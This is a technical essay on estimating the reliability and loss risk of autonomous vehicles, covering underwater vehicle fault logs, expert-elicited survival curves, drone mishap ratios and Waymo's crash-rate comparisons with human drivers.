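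Neither missions nor kilometres are enough by themselves as a unit of exposure when some faults come with every launch and others build up with distance. Suppose a vehicle averages 0.2 faults per mission, whatever the mission's length, plus 0.01 per kilometre. It will average 0.3 faults per mission on 10 km missions and 0.72 on 52 km missions. On the longer missions, its rate per mission more than doubles and its rate per kilometre more than halves, although the vehicle has not changed.

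For a fair comparison, one person would have to recode both sets of original log sheets under the same rules, ideally without knowing which vehicle each sheet came from. The analyst would then compare launch and recovery faults per mission and underway faults per kilometre, using missions of similar length, depth and purpose. The analyst should keep test campaigns separate from scientific ones, since tests are meant to find faults, and should also count minor and serious faults separately, which the published rates do not.

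### Faults and mishaps in military drones

Operators of military drones have enough accidents to compare the two rates directly. Griffiths and colleagues took the figures for three American types and calculated about 98 faults per mishap for the Predator, 33 for the Pioneer and 161 for the Hunter. The calculation is

faults per mishap = 100,000 / (hours between faults × mishaps per 100,000 hours).

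The Predator had 32 hours between faults and 32 mishaps per 100,000 hours, which gives about 98 faults per mishap. The figures behind this ratio don't support treating it as a property of drones, or of autonomous vehicles in general, or using it to predict losses from a fault log.

They appear in the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Roadmap* (2002), which gives separate mishap rates for successive versions of each aircraft and a combined rate for each type. The three published ratios pair the fault interval of one version with the combined mishap rate. Matching each version with its own mishap rate gives different results:

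| Version | Hours between faults | Mishaps per 100,000 hours | Faults per mishap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator RQ-1A | 32.0 | 43 | 73 |
| Predator RQ-1B | 55.1 | 31 | 59 |
| Pioneer RQ-2A | 9.1 | 363 | 30 |
| Pioneer RQ-2B | 28.6 | 139 | 25 |
| Hunter, after 1996 | 11.3 | 16 | 553 |

The Hunter's ratio more than triples, but it is also the least certain. The three types together had only just reached 100,000 flight hours, and the Predator had flown more than half of them, so the Hunter's rate of 16 per 100,000 hours must come from fewer than eight accidents.

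The Hunter's history shows how engineers can change the ratio of faults to mishaps. Three of the aircraft crashed within a few weeks in 1995, and the Pentagon decided not to order full production. Investigators traced the crashes mainly to the servo actuators, the small motors that move the control surfaces. Engineers fitted better actuators, which lasted about seven times as long between failures, and improved the data link and engine. The mishap rate fell from 255 to 16 per 100,000 hours, while the time between faults rose only from about four hours to just over 11. On those figures, the Hunter went from roughly 98 faults per mishap to 553, because the engineers had removed the faults that caused crashes and left many of the others.

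The Pentagon also defined faults more narrowly, counting failures that made the crew abort or cancel a mission, including cancellations before take-off. Most of the 507 REMUS entries would not count by that standard. Dividing 507 by the three published ratios predicts between three and 15 lost vehicles, but none were lost. Dividing the 28 missions with unrequested aborts by the same ratios predicts between 0.2 and 0.8 losses, which is compatible with none. This doesn't validate the ratios for AUVs, because so few aborts could hardly contradict them, but it shows that much of the apparent difference comes from definitions.

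The same mismatch affects Griffiths and colleagues' comparison of the REMUS figure of 1.28 hours with the Pioneer's 9.1. They call the REMUS result unimpressive at first sight and attribute it to minor recurring faults. If only missions with unrequested aborts are counted, the two REMUS vehicles ran for about 23 hours per event, longer than the early Pioneer or Hunter drones. The measures still don't quite match, because the drone figures include missions that never started.

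The number of mishaps depends on how they are defined, too. The Roadmap used a damage threshold of $1 million for the most serious class. The threshold is now $2.5 million, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off*. Raising the threshold removes some accidents from the count, which increases the number of faults per mishap even if the aircraft fail as often as before.

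A ratio could be useful within one fleet if the aircraft, the missions and both definitions stayed the same. But a sensible operator fixes dangerous faults first, which makes last year's ratio out of date.

### Agreement between coders

Rates from different organisations are comparable only if their coders would classify the same events in the same way. The Pentagon's reviewers found that reliability records were inconsistent and sometimes inaccurate or incomplete, and their first recommendation was a single format with agreed definitions. The Office of the Secretary of Defense gives three figures for the Hunter's hours between failures: 11.3 for the system, 16.3 from the contractor, and nearly 20 for the aircraft without the rest of the system.

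Published estimates of the share of mishaps due to human error vary even more. Adams (2005) reports that a Pentagon study attributed 17 percent of drone mishaps to human error, that other studies put the figure between 34 and 51 percent, and that an Air Force study found human factors in 133 of 221 accidents, or 60 percent. These studies did not all count the same events. The Air Force study included accidents that caused little more than $20,000 in damage. The Pentagon study's 17 percent matches the average share of human and ground-related failures in the Roadmap. The failures in the Roadmap are aborted and cancelled missions, most of which involved no crash.

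To measure disagreement between coders, two people have to code the same entries without consulting each other. The percentage on which they agree can flatter them when most entries are harmless. If each coder marked 92 percent of the entries as harmless at random, they would still agree on 85 percent. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

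With 95 percent observed agreement and 85 percent expected by chance, kappa is about 0.66, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. An Autosub-style list can be consistent, but kappa cannot be calculated for it because only one person condensed it from mission reports.

Software can code far more log entries than people can, but recent results don't justify using its counts unchecked. The 65 percent acceptance rate in Malyi and colleagues' wind-turbine study covers only records that the language model changed, so it doesn't measure the model's accuracy on the whole archive. The 68 percent agreement on Sentry's dive reports measures consistency rather than accuracy, because two models can give the same wrong answer.

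Even a much better classifier can distort a fault rate when real faults are rare. Suppose 40 of the 507 REMUS entries are real faults, 467 are harmless, and a program codes 95 percent of each kind correctly. It will flag 38 of the real faults and about 23 harmless entries, so more than a third of the 61 flagged entries are false alarms. Counting all 61 as faults gives a mean distance between faults of 66 km instead of 101 km.

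An analyst can correct the total without correcting every entry. If the program flags *A* of *N* entries, detects a share *d* of real faults and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless messages, the estimated number of real faults is

(*A* − *f N*) / (*d* − *f*).

In this example, with *d* at 0.95 and *f* at 0.05, the formula recovers the 40 real faults. In practice, coders have to estimate *d* and *f* from a sample they label by hand. A random sample of 50 entries would contain only about four real faults, too few to estimate *d*, so they should check a larger share of the flagged entries and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. They also need to check some unflagged entries to find any missed faults.

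## Estimating the risk of loss from logged faults

Because AUVs are rarely lost, engineers at the National Oceanography Centre in Southampton, which runs the Autosub vehicles, estimate the risk of loss from logged faults rather than from the number of losses. They ask experts how likely each fault was to end in the loss of the vehicle, and combine the answers with the distances covered on past missions. This gives a curve showing the estimated chance of surviving a mission of any given length.

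### Asking experts about each fault

Griffiths tried an early version in 2003 with himself as the only expert, classing each fault as either certain to cause a loss or harmless. Critics found this too insular. *Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV* (Brito, Griffiths and Trembranis, 2008) describes a larger exercise with ten experts from outside the organisation. Eight of them estimated the probability that each of 63 faults from Autosub3's missions would lead to a loss in each of four environments. The other two answered a differently worded questionnaire that the risk model doesn't use, so some papers mention eight experts and others ten.

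The experts had a description of each environment:

- In open water, far from the coast, the vehicle can usually surface or settle on the seabed and report its position.
- The coastal case is a busy bay up to 40 metres deep, with tidal currents of 1 to 1.5 metres per second.
- The sea ice is up to 2 metres thick, with occasional icebergs and a ship that can break through it.
- An ice shelf is typically 180 metres thick at its seaward edge, and a vehicle stranded beneath it has almost no chance of recovery.

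The eight experts returned 1,863 of the 2,016 possible judgments and rated their confidence in each from 1 to 5. Brito and colleagues then averaged the answers for each fault, weighted by confidence:

*p* = Σ *wⱼqⱼ* / Σ *wⱼ*

Here *qⱼ* is expert *j*'s probability, *wⱼ* is that expert's confidence rating, and *p* is the pooled probability.

One extreme answer can dominate such an average. When Autosub3 failed to home in on its ship and headed off in an uncontrolled direction, seven experts put the probability of loss in open water at 0.01 or less, and one put it at 0.1. The average was 0.021, and the one high answer accounted for about three quarters of it. A logarithmic pool, which multiplies the answers instead of adding them, would have given 0.0065. But it has a worse defect, because a single answer of zero makes the pooled probability zero regardless of the others. This would have happened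 for 35 of the 63 faults in open water, so Brito and colleagues kept the average.

The experts disagreed partly because the fault descriptions were brief. In one case, the crew had removed a sonar, which caused Autosub3 to head off out of control. One expert put the probability of loss in open water at 0.8, assuming that the vehicle was 15 km away and that the systems for tracking it and calling it to the surface had also failed. Another, assuming that those systems still worked, put it at 0.005. In a second case, the crew noticed before launch that the propulsion motor felt rough and replaced its bearings. Most of the experts saw little danger, but two imagined the fault being discovered during a mission and gave very high probabilities of loss.

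Brito and colleagues made 16 recommendations that experts reconsider particular answers. They expected the revisions to lower the estimated risk, but their estimates for Autosub3's next Antarctic campaign used the original answers. The experts' background information also stated that only two AUVs had ever attempted missions under an ice shelf and that both had been lost, which may have raised their estimates of the risk there. Such information can help experts calibrate their answers, but two vehicles are a very small sample, and neither was Autosub3.

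### From single faults to a survival curve

If several faults occur on one mission, the simplest way to combine them is

*P*(loss) = 1 − ∏(1 − *pᵢ*).

Here *pᵢ* is the probability that fault *i* causes a loss, and ∏ means multiplying the terms for all the faults. For three faults with probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.20, the chance of surviving all three is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.752, so the chance of a loss is about 25 percent. The formula assumes that the faults act independently.

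To estimate the risk of a future mission, an analyst also needs to know how many past missions went equally far without trouble. The Southampton team adapted the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical statisticians use to estimate how long patients survive when some are still alive at the end of a study. In the original version, each patient has either died or survived the period of observation. The extended version allows for faults that only might have caused a loss:

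*S*(*r*) = ∏ (*nᵢ* − *pᵢ*) / *nᵢ*, over all faults with *rᵢ* < *r*.

*S*(*r*) is the estimated probability that the vehicle survives to distance *r*. Fault *i* appeared at distance *rᵢ* and has a pooled probability *pᵢ* of causing a loss in the chosen environment. *nᵢ* is the number of past missions still under way just before *rᵢ*. If every *pᵢ* is 0 or 1, the formula reduces to the ordinary Kaplan–Meier estimator.

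Suppose a vehicle has completed ten missions. Seven ended between 10 and 40 km, and the others ended at 100, 150 and 200 km. The same kind of fault appeared three times, with a 0.5 probability of loss each time:

| Distance at which the fault appeared | Missions still under way | Factor | Estimated survival afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 10 | 9.5/10 = 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 120 km | 2 | 1.5/2 = 0.75 | 0.71 |
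| 180 km | 1 | 0.5/1 = 0.50 | 0.36 |

The fault at 180 km halves the estimate because only one mission went that far. If that mission had ended at 170 km, the curve would have stopped there at 0.71. The long-distance end of a survival curve can therefore depend on a single mission, even when the record looks substantial.

*Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments* (Brito, Griffiths and Challenor, 2010) later added formulas for the estimator's variance and confidence limits. The limits help show where too few missions remain for a precise estimate, but they can't correct a *pᵢ* that the experts misjudged.

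The estimator also requires the distance at which each fault appeared. If the analyst knows only the mission length and enters the fault at that distance, a fault during the launch of a 200 km mission will appear to have happened after 200 km of travel. This could badly distort the curve for a vehicle such as Autosub, whose faults mostly occurred around launch or recovery.

### Planning the Pine Island Glacier campaign

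Autosub3's next campaign was in January 2009 at Pine Island Glacier in Antarctica, where scientists wanted to find out how warm deep water gets under the floating ice and melts it. They specified a minimum and a desired set of missions, each with and without sea ice in front of the glacier. The desired set without sea ice was three 60 km missions in open water, three 60 km missions under the ice shelf and three 120 km missions under the shelf. The director of the National Oceanography Centre then set the highest acceptable probability of losing the vehicle. Under the centre's procedure, this limit takes account of the vehicle's value and the costs of operating and replacing it.

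Brito and colleagues did not put all eight experts into one pool. They divided them into optimists and pessimists and calculated a survival curve for each group. According to Brito and Griffiths, even the optimists' estimates were far above the director's limits:

| Missions | Accepted probability of loss | First estimate, optimists to pessimists | Monitored distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum set, no sea ice | 0.10 | 0.26 to 0.56 | 28 km |
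| Minimum set, with sea ice | 0.17 | 0.40 to 0.81 | 33 km |
| Desired set, no sea ice | 0.20 | 0.53 to 0.86 | 43 km |
| Desired set, with sea ice | 0.23 | 0.64 to 0.96 | 48 km |

Griffiths's own judgments, which counted each fault as either a certain loss or no loss, had given 0.54 to 0.80 for the desired set without sea ice. Consulting eight more people therefore widened the range but hardly changed the lower figure. The agreement on the lower figure is weaker support than it seems, because one of the eight based some answers on a survival graph that Griffiths had published.

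The engineers reduced the estimates in two ways. First, they removed mission 402's faults from the data. Nearly three days into that mission, an actuator for one of the vehicle's fins had flooded and the fin had stuck. The team had since redesigned the actuator and considered the problem solved.

Removing a repaired fault makes sense, because the curve is meant to describe the vehicle as it is now. But mission 402 had five faults, and it was uncertain whether some of them were linked. In the log, the network failure that made the vehicle abort is only "possibly" attributed to the actuator or motor problems. A new part can also bring new faults. Autosub3 first used a new design of rudder actuator on mission 415. The actuator overheated and seized, and the vehicle spent most of the mission circling. A more cautious analyst would keep a repaired fault in the data at a reduced probability until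 the new part had covered a comparable distance.

The second change was to monitor the vehicle over the first stretch of each mission, in water where the crew could recover it if something failed. This helps only if the risk per kilometre falls as the mission goes on. It did in the optimists' curve for the ice shelf, where the probability of survival fell by about 0.1 in the first 30 km and by only 0.02 over the next 70 km.

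A Kaplan–Meier curve drops in steps and is flat between them, so it often gives the same survival probability for two different distances. To calculate the benefit of monitoring, the engineers fitted a smooth Weibull curve to the experts' judgments:

*S*(*r*) = exp[−(*r*/*α*)^*β*]

The scale *α* sets how far the vehicle is likely to get, and the shape *β* sets how the risk changes along the way. If *β* is below 1, the risk per kilometre falls with distance. If *β* is 1, the risk stays constant, so a vehicle that has survived the monitored stretch is no safer over the next 60 km than one that has just started. To fit the curve, the engineers made 1,000 copies of each fault and marked a share of them as losses, equal to the fault's probability of loss. A fault with a 0.3 probability of loss became 300 losses and 700 survivals.

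If *F*(*r*) = 1 − *S*(*r*) is the probability of loss by distance *r*, then the probability of losing the vehicle before distance *x*, given that it has survived to distance *y*, is

[*F*(*x*) − *F*(*y*)] / [1 − *F*(*y*)].

With 25 km monitored, the estimated risk of loss for the desired missions without sea ice fell to 0.30. The engineers then looked for the shortest distance that would meet the director's limit of 0.20, and found it was 43 km. Choosing the shortest distance left no margin for error in the estimate.

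The calculation depended on favourable assumptions. It included ten fault-free 5 km missions that Autosub3 had not yet carried out. When Brito and colleagues replaced these missions with trials from the summer of 2008, which included a dangerous fault, the monitored distance for the same missions rose to 48 km. More importantly, they calculated the effect of both changes only for the optimists. For the ice shelf, two of the eight experts were optimists.

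The 2008 study is inconsistent about which two experts were the optimists for the ice shelf. The text names Barbara Fletcher and Clayton Jones, whose average probabilities of loss were the lowest, at about 0.07 each. The table of groups used in the model lists Jones and Tom Curtin, whose average was 0.20. If the table is correct, the "optimistic" curve was less optimistic than it could have been. Either way, the estimate that met the limit left out the judgments of six experts, most of whom thought loss was much more likely.

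### The collision on mission 431

The crew found no sea ice at Pine Island Bay. After an open-water test, Autosub3 completed three missions that each took it 30 km under the ice shelf and back. On the fourth, mission 431, its collision avoidance failed 55 km from the edge of the ice shelf, and it hit the ice. The impact damaged its nose, a connector and the plumbing of a water sensor, but it still returned to the meeting point in open water.

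The same mission had discovered a ridge about 300 metres high on the seabed, and the scientists asked for two more missions to study it, each covering about 100 km under the ice. Three experts on the centre's staff estimated a 0.58 probability that a collision like the one on mission 431 would cause a loss under an ice shelf. After adding this estimate and a minor fault to the model, Brito and Griffiths estimated the risk of loss at about 5 percent for each new mission and 9 percent for the two together, with 48 km monitored.

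With distance in kilometres, the curve's published parameters, *α* = 3,055 and *β* = 0.5716, give *F*(48) = 0.089 and *F*(100) = 0.132. The formula then gives a risk of loss of 4.7 percent for one mission and just over 9 percent for two, which matches the published figures. But this calculation includes the 48 monitored kilometres in the 100 km mission, so only 52 km would be under the ice.

If the vehicle covers 48 km under observation and then 100 km under the ice, *x* should be 148, which gives a risk of 8.1 percent for one mission and 15.5 percent for two. This reading fits the planned missions better. It also matches the same team's later calculation of the benefit of monitoring a REMUS, which added the monitored distance to the distance that followed. The published estimate therefore seems to have understated the risk considerably, even if the rest of the model was right.

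Neither of the actual missions could have included 48 km of monitoring before the vehicle went under the ice. Mission 433 covered 157 km, at least 110 km of it under the ice, because the vehicle went 55 km in and then came back. That left at most 47 km outside the ice, including the return to the ship. Mission 434 covered 167 km, and its described route under the ice was about 130 km, which left about 37 km. The team could have reached 48 km only by also counting distance from another run, such as the 27 km test after the repairs.

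A more basic problem was that all the missions in the original risk model had taken place in open water, where an AUV can't hit the underside of an ice shelf. The experts could judge how dangerous a logged fault, such as a failing motor or a flooded actuator, would be under ice, but the logs contained no such collision for them to judge. When the collision was added to the model, the open-water missions still counted as having avoided one.

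A rough alternative is to count only the four missions that had gone under the ice. One collision in four missions, with a 0.58 probability of loss, gives a risk of 0.58/4, or 14.5 percent per mission, and 27 percent for two. This figure is very uncertain because it depends on one event. It may also be too high, because the scientists had asked for one mission to turn at a set point and stay away from where the glacier meets the seabed, and for the other to go only about 30 km in. Still, the calculation shows how much the published estimate depended on treating open-water missions as evidence about ice.

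The director authorised both missions. After completing the test run without a fault, Autosub3 returned safely from missions 433 and 434. It covered 510 km under the ice during the campaign. Even at a 27 percent risk of loss, the vehicle would have had nearly a three in four chance of returning from both missions, so its return does little to show which estimate was more accurate. Given the value of studying the ridge, the decision may have been sensible at any of these levels of risk, though a director who might accept a 9 percent risk could reasonably refuse a 27 percent risk.

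### The REMUS estimates

The Southampton team also applied the method to the two Boomerang vehicles. Griffiths and colleagues asked four experts to judge the 37 kinds of fault in the REMUS log. Each expert gave five values for each kind of fault: the lowest and highest plausible probability of loss, the median and the two quartiles. This required 740 values, whereas asking about every log entry separately would have required 10,140.

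The optimists estimated the probability of loss on a coastal mission of 14 km, the median length, at 0.003, and the pessimists estimated it at 0.019. For 25 km under sea ice, their estimates were 0.046 and 0.22. Griffiths and colleagues considered the gap between the two groups large enough to make the analysis "of limited value".

Part of the gap came from how the experts were grouped. They were classed as optimists or pessimists based on their answers for each mission and environment, so the same person could be in different groups on different missions. Sorting answers into low and high this way will produce a gap even if nobody is consistently optimistic. But two of the four experts were consistently pessimistic, so the grouping doesn't explain all of it.

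Some individual answers also needed checking. One expert's highest estimate of the probability of loss was 0.8, for a mission on which the vehicle was stuck under floating kelp for hours. But in the written explanation, the expert assumed a probability of 0.5. A short conversation would have shown which number the expert meant.

Griffiths and colleagues also report a "mean distance to loss" of 3,248 km for the optimists and 504 km for the pessimists, but these figures are medians. They calculated them by taking the number of 14 km missions after which the chance of a loss reaches 50 percent (232 for the optimists and 36 for the pessimists) and multiplying it by 14. If the risk of loss, *p*, is the same on every mission, the mean number of missions up to and including the loss is 1/*p*. This is about 333 missions or 4,700 km for the optimists, and 53 missions or 740 km for the pessimists.

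The difference between medians and means affects the study's comparison with military drones, whose mishap rates are averages. Dividing the two medians by the REMUS's 7.95 km between faults gave 408 and 63 faults per loss. Using means instead gives about 590 and 93.

The study advises avoiding missions of more than 40 km, where estimated survival drops markedly. This advice is also less certain than the curve makes it look, because only about a quarter of the missions were longer than 40 km and none reached 60 km. A few faults on the longest dives could have produced much of the drop, though avoiding long missions may still be wise.

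Griffiths and colleagues planned to bring the experts together to agree on a distribution for each fault. Brito, Griffiths and colleagues (2012) later developed a framework based on this kind of group judgment in *A Behavioral probabilistic risk assessment framework for managing autonomous underwater vehicle deployments*. Meeting as a group should remove misunderstandings about the facts, but confident members can sway the others. As a reasonable compromise, the experts could discuss what happened and which backup systems were working, then write down their probabilities privately.

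### Testing the independence assumption

Griffiths and colleagues report that they checked the REMUS faults and found no dependence between those that occurred on the same mission. The log supports this for some faults, such as the noisy depth sensor, which appeared alone on eight missions after its first occurrence and together with other faults 33 times. The 33 joint occurrences need not indicate a link, because the vehicles averaged more than two other faults per mission. If these had been scattered at random, the depth fault would have occurred with at least one of them about nine times in ten.

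Other faults clearly depend on each other. For example, one approach to the seabed can produce both a failed tilt test and an emergency-climb message. An expert who gives each message a 0.005 probability of loss may have the same danger in mind both times. If so, the formula's result for that approach, almost 0.01, is about twice what the expert intended.

Dependence can also make the formula give too low a figure. Suppose a propulsion failure has a 0.05 probability of causing a loss when the emergency beacon works, and a beacon failure has a 0.02 probability of causing one when the propulsion works. The formula gives 0.069 for both failures together. But a drifting vehicle that nobody can locate may be more likely to be lost than recovered. The experts' answers of 0.8 and 0.005 for the runaway Autosub3 illustrate how much their estimates depend on the state of the backup systems. Mission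 402 may have been a case of linked faults, if the flooded actuator caused the network failure that cut off part of the emergency system.

The assumption causes a different problem when one kind of fault keeps recurring. The message about being stuck on the surface appeared 133 times in the REMUS log, and one expert gave it a 0.005 probability of loss. Treating the 133 occurrences as independent gives

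1 − 0.995^133 ≈ 0.49.

The same expert assigned a 0.005 probability of loss to each of the seven most common log items. These items appeared 452 times in total in the study's table, so the expert's estimate implies a 90 percent chance that these mostly routine messages would have caused at least one loss. The other experts gave most of them much lower probabilities.

An expert who answers 0.005 may be averaging over different possibilities about the fault. Suppose the expert thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the message is always harmless and a 10 percent chance that it causes a loss one time in 20. The average is 0.005. If the message is harmless, it is harmless all 133 times, so the chance of at least one loss is about 10 percent rather than 49 percent. The expert's uncertainty about the fault makes the occurrences statistically dependent, even if nothing physical connects them.

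Griffiths and colleagues knew that their experts had considered each occurrence of a fault on its own, not the combined effect of many. An analyst could also ask each expert how many losses they would expect in 1,000 occurrences and how sure they are of that number. For faults that occur together, the experts could judge the whole mission, including which backups were still working. This would take them longer, but the analyst could limit it to missions where a fault affected communication, navigation or the emergency systems.

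### Adapting the judgments to other conditions

The experts judged the sea-ice risk for one ship and one type of ice, and asking them again for every new combination would be impractical. *A Bayesian Approach for Predicting Risk of Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Loss* therefore uses a Bayesian belief network, in which linked nodes represent quantities and tables specify how the probabilities at one node depend on those at others.

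The network starts with the experts' probability that a given fault will cause a loss in the reference conditions. The analyst enters the thickness of the ice, the share of the sea it covers and the ship's icebreaking class. The network adjusts the probability first for the danger the ice poses to the vehicle, and then for how quickly the ship could rescue it. After repeating this for every fault, the analyst puts the revised probabilities into the extended Kaplan–Meier formula.

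In one example, from Autosub2's 2004 work off Greenland, there was a lot of open water between the floes, and the median risk to the vehicle fell from 0.03–0.1 to 0.01–0.03. In an Antarctic example, the ice cover was complete and mostly 2 metres thick, and the ship could barely move. The 95th percentile of the risk distribution rose from 0.03–0.1 to 0.2–0.3.

The adjustments are themselves expert judgments. The study tests whether they are plausible, such as whether the danger to the vehicle rises with ice thickness, but it doesn't compare the results with actual losses. Its tests miss an apparent error in the published tables. In the mildest ice conditions, a fault with a reference probability of 0.1–0.2 stays in that range or moves to 0.03–0.1, but a more dangerous fault, at 0.2–0.3, most often moves to 0.01–0.03. Unless this is a misprint, the network can rate the more dangerous fault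 as the safer one. Checking that more dangerous faults stay more dangerous in every kind of ice would have caught this.

Other researchers have tried to include more than the vehicle and the ice. *Fuzzy System Dynamics Risk Analysis (FuSDRA) of Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations* (2019) applies system dynamics, which models how factors influence each other over time, to Antarctic missions. Fuzzy logic lets analysts use ratings such as "high" where they have no measurements. This could help with influences that a fault log doesn't record, such as crew experience, but analysts still have to estimate how strong each influence is.

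The Southampton method leaves out faults that never enter the log. If a crack in the hull goes unnoticed, nobody will ask an expert about it, and it will add nothing to the estimated risk. Inspection and near-miss reports from other operators could supply some of the missing faults, but only if the analyst can also find out how many missions those operators' vehicles completed without such faults.

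## What operation without an accident can show

Expert estimates of this kind start from what went wrong. An operator also has a record of missions that ended safely, such as the 189 missions of the two Boomerang vehicles. A clean record puts an upper limit on the estimated probability of a loss, though it can't show that a loss is impossible.

### The bound after a clean record

Suppose every mission carries the same probability *p* of losing the vehicle, and the missions are independent. The chance of completing *n* missions without a loss is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. By the usual convention, an analyst rules out any *p* that would produce such a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. The largest value left satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives

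*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The approximation works for large *n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 189 missions the bound is about 1.6 percent per mission, or one loss in 64 missions.

This figure is an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it. A vehicle with a one-in-a-million risk would probably have the same record. The calculation also does not give a 95 percent probability that the risk is below 1.6 percent, because that would require an assumption about the risk before the first mission.

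The bound also falls slowly. Bringing it down to 0.3 percent would take about 1,000 missions without a loss, or 42 years at the pace of the two Boomerangs. A single loss in the 189 missions would have raised it to 2.5 percent.

### Checking the experts against the record

The optimistic experts put the risk of a median coastal mission, 14 km long, at 0.3 percent, and the pessimists put it at 1.9 percent. If all 189 missions had been median ones, the chance of a clean record would be

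- 0.997^189 ≈ 57 percent on the optimists' figure
- 0.981^189 ≈ 2.7 percent on the pessimists' figure.

The record is therefore about 21 times as probable if the optimists are right as it is if the pessimists are right. Griffiths and colleagues also concluded from the 189 missions that the pessimists were "too pessimistic".

Treating every mission as a median one probably makes the pessimists' estimate look more plausible than it is, because the average mission was longer, at 21 km. The total distance equals 288 median missions. If risk grows in proportion to distance, the pessimists' estimate implies only a 0.4 percent chance of a clean record.

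However, this isn't an independent test. Griffiths and colleagues reminded the experts beforehand that neither vehicle had been lost, so the optimists may have chosen figures that fitted the record.

The clean record also depended partly on luck and on the crew. On one mission, somebody had reversed the transponders that the vehicle navigated by, and it almost ran onto rocks before the crew rescued it. On two other missions, it sank beside the pier and spent four hours under floating kelp. If it had an even chance of being lost on each of those two, the team had at most a one in four chance of finishing without a loss. The bound of 1.6 percent therefore applies to the vehicle only when a crew can reach it.

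### From missions to millions of miles

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. The United States had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A fleet would have to drive that far without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need more than 12 years. Showing a death rate 20 percent lower than that of human drivers would take about 5 billion miles, according to the summary of the RAND study in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020).

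At that time, 275 million miles seemed unachievable for a test programme. In 2020, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven just over 20 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

The 275-million-mile calculation assumes no deaths, so reaching that distance isn't enough if any occur. The California State Assembly counted two deaths in crashes that autonomous-vehicle companies had reported to the federal government since 2021. If both involved Waymo cars, the distance needed would rise to about 580 million miles. Waymo considers its mileage too low to compare fatal crashes separately.

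### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Less severe crashes are common enough to compare with those of human drivers. Waymo takes its crash data from the reports it must file with the federal government, and counts crashes regardless of fault. The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes and traffic volumes in the same areas. It covers passenger vehicles on surface streets and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most.

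The comparison uses crashed vehicles per million miles for both robotaxis and human drivers, because counting crashes would distort it. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash but two crashed vehicles in 200 miles. A robotaxi that hits another company's car after 100 miles has the same rate of crashed vehicles, but it would look twice as dangerous if the human rate were based on crashes.

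Waymo's results up to June 2026 were:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The top row rests on about three Waymo crashes, where the benchmark predicts 58. That difference is far too large to be due to chance, although with so few crashes the true reduction could be anywhere between about 85 and 99 percent. Waymo's reported reduction in serious crashes rose from 92 percent at 170 million miles to 94 percent at 220 million, but one or two crashes more or fewer could account for that change.

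For the bottom row, Waymo raises the human figure to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74 percent.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, checked the comparison by removing trivial crashes from the robotaxi side rather than adding unreported ones to the human side. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body that insurers fund. They read descriptions of 736 crashes from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22 percent qualified, even counting the doubtful cases.

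That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers in the same areas. The rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower, almost the same reduction as Waymo's own figure. In two-vehicle rear-end crashes, another driver hit the Waymo 13 times and the Waymo hit the other vehicle twice.

The two analyses agree overall, but their benchmarks differ widely. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Waymo's figure includes estimated unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy districts its cars serve, whereas Teoh and colleagues' covers the whole urban area. The reduction for San Francisco is 90 percent by Waymo's method and 76 percent by theirs. Both methods show that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes, but the exact percentage for a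 city depends heavily on the method.

Zero deaths in those 50 million miles is much weaker evidence. At the rate Teoh and colleagues found, human drivers would average about one fatal crash over that distance, and would have none about a third of the time.

Teoh and colleagues also raise several doubts about what such comparisons show:

- About half of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, which left fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes fell by a similar amount.
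- The average human driver includes drunk, distracted and aggressive ones, so beating the average doesn't make a car "safe".
- Judging from a short description whether someone would have called the police is subjective.
- No national rule requires companies to report mileage. Only Waymo publishes enough to calculate a rate, and outsiders have to rely on its figures.

The human average also includes old cars without modern safety features. To account for this, the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied insurance claims over 25 million miles and compared Waymo with people driving recent models. Waymo had 90 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than those drivers and 92 percent fewer than drivers overall, so the age of the cars explains little of the gap. The share due to impaired drivers is harder to estimate, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

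### What the bound assumes

The rule 3/*n* holds only if the system hasn't changed, future missions resemble past ones, the missions are independent, and somebody would have noticed every relevant event.

The last condition is easy to meet when the event is the loss of an AUV, since no crew overlooks a missing vehicle. It is much harder to meet for leaks. If the record captures only a fraction *d* of the relevant events, the chance of an empty record after *n* missions is (1 − *pd*)^*n*, and the bound becomes about

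3/(*nd*).

If the sensors catch half of all leaks, 189 missions without a leak warning put an upper limit of just over 3 percent on the risk of a leak per mission. If they catch one leak in ten, the limit is about 16 percent. If the sensors might be unplugged, *d*, the share of leaks they catch, could be zero, and the log then sets no limit.

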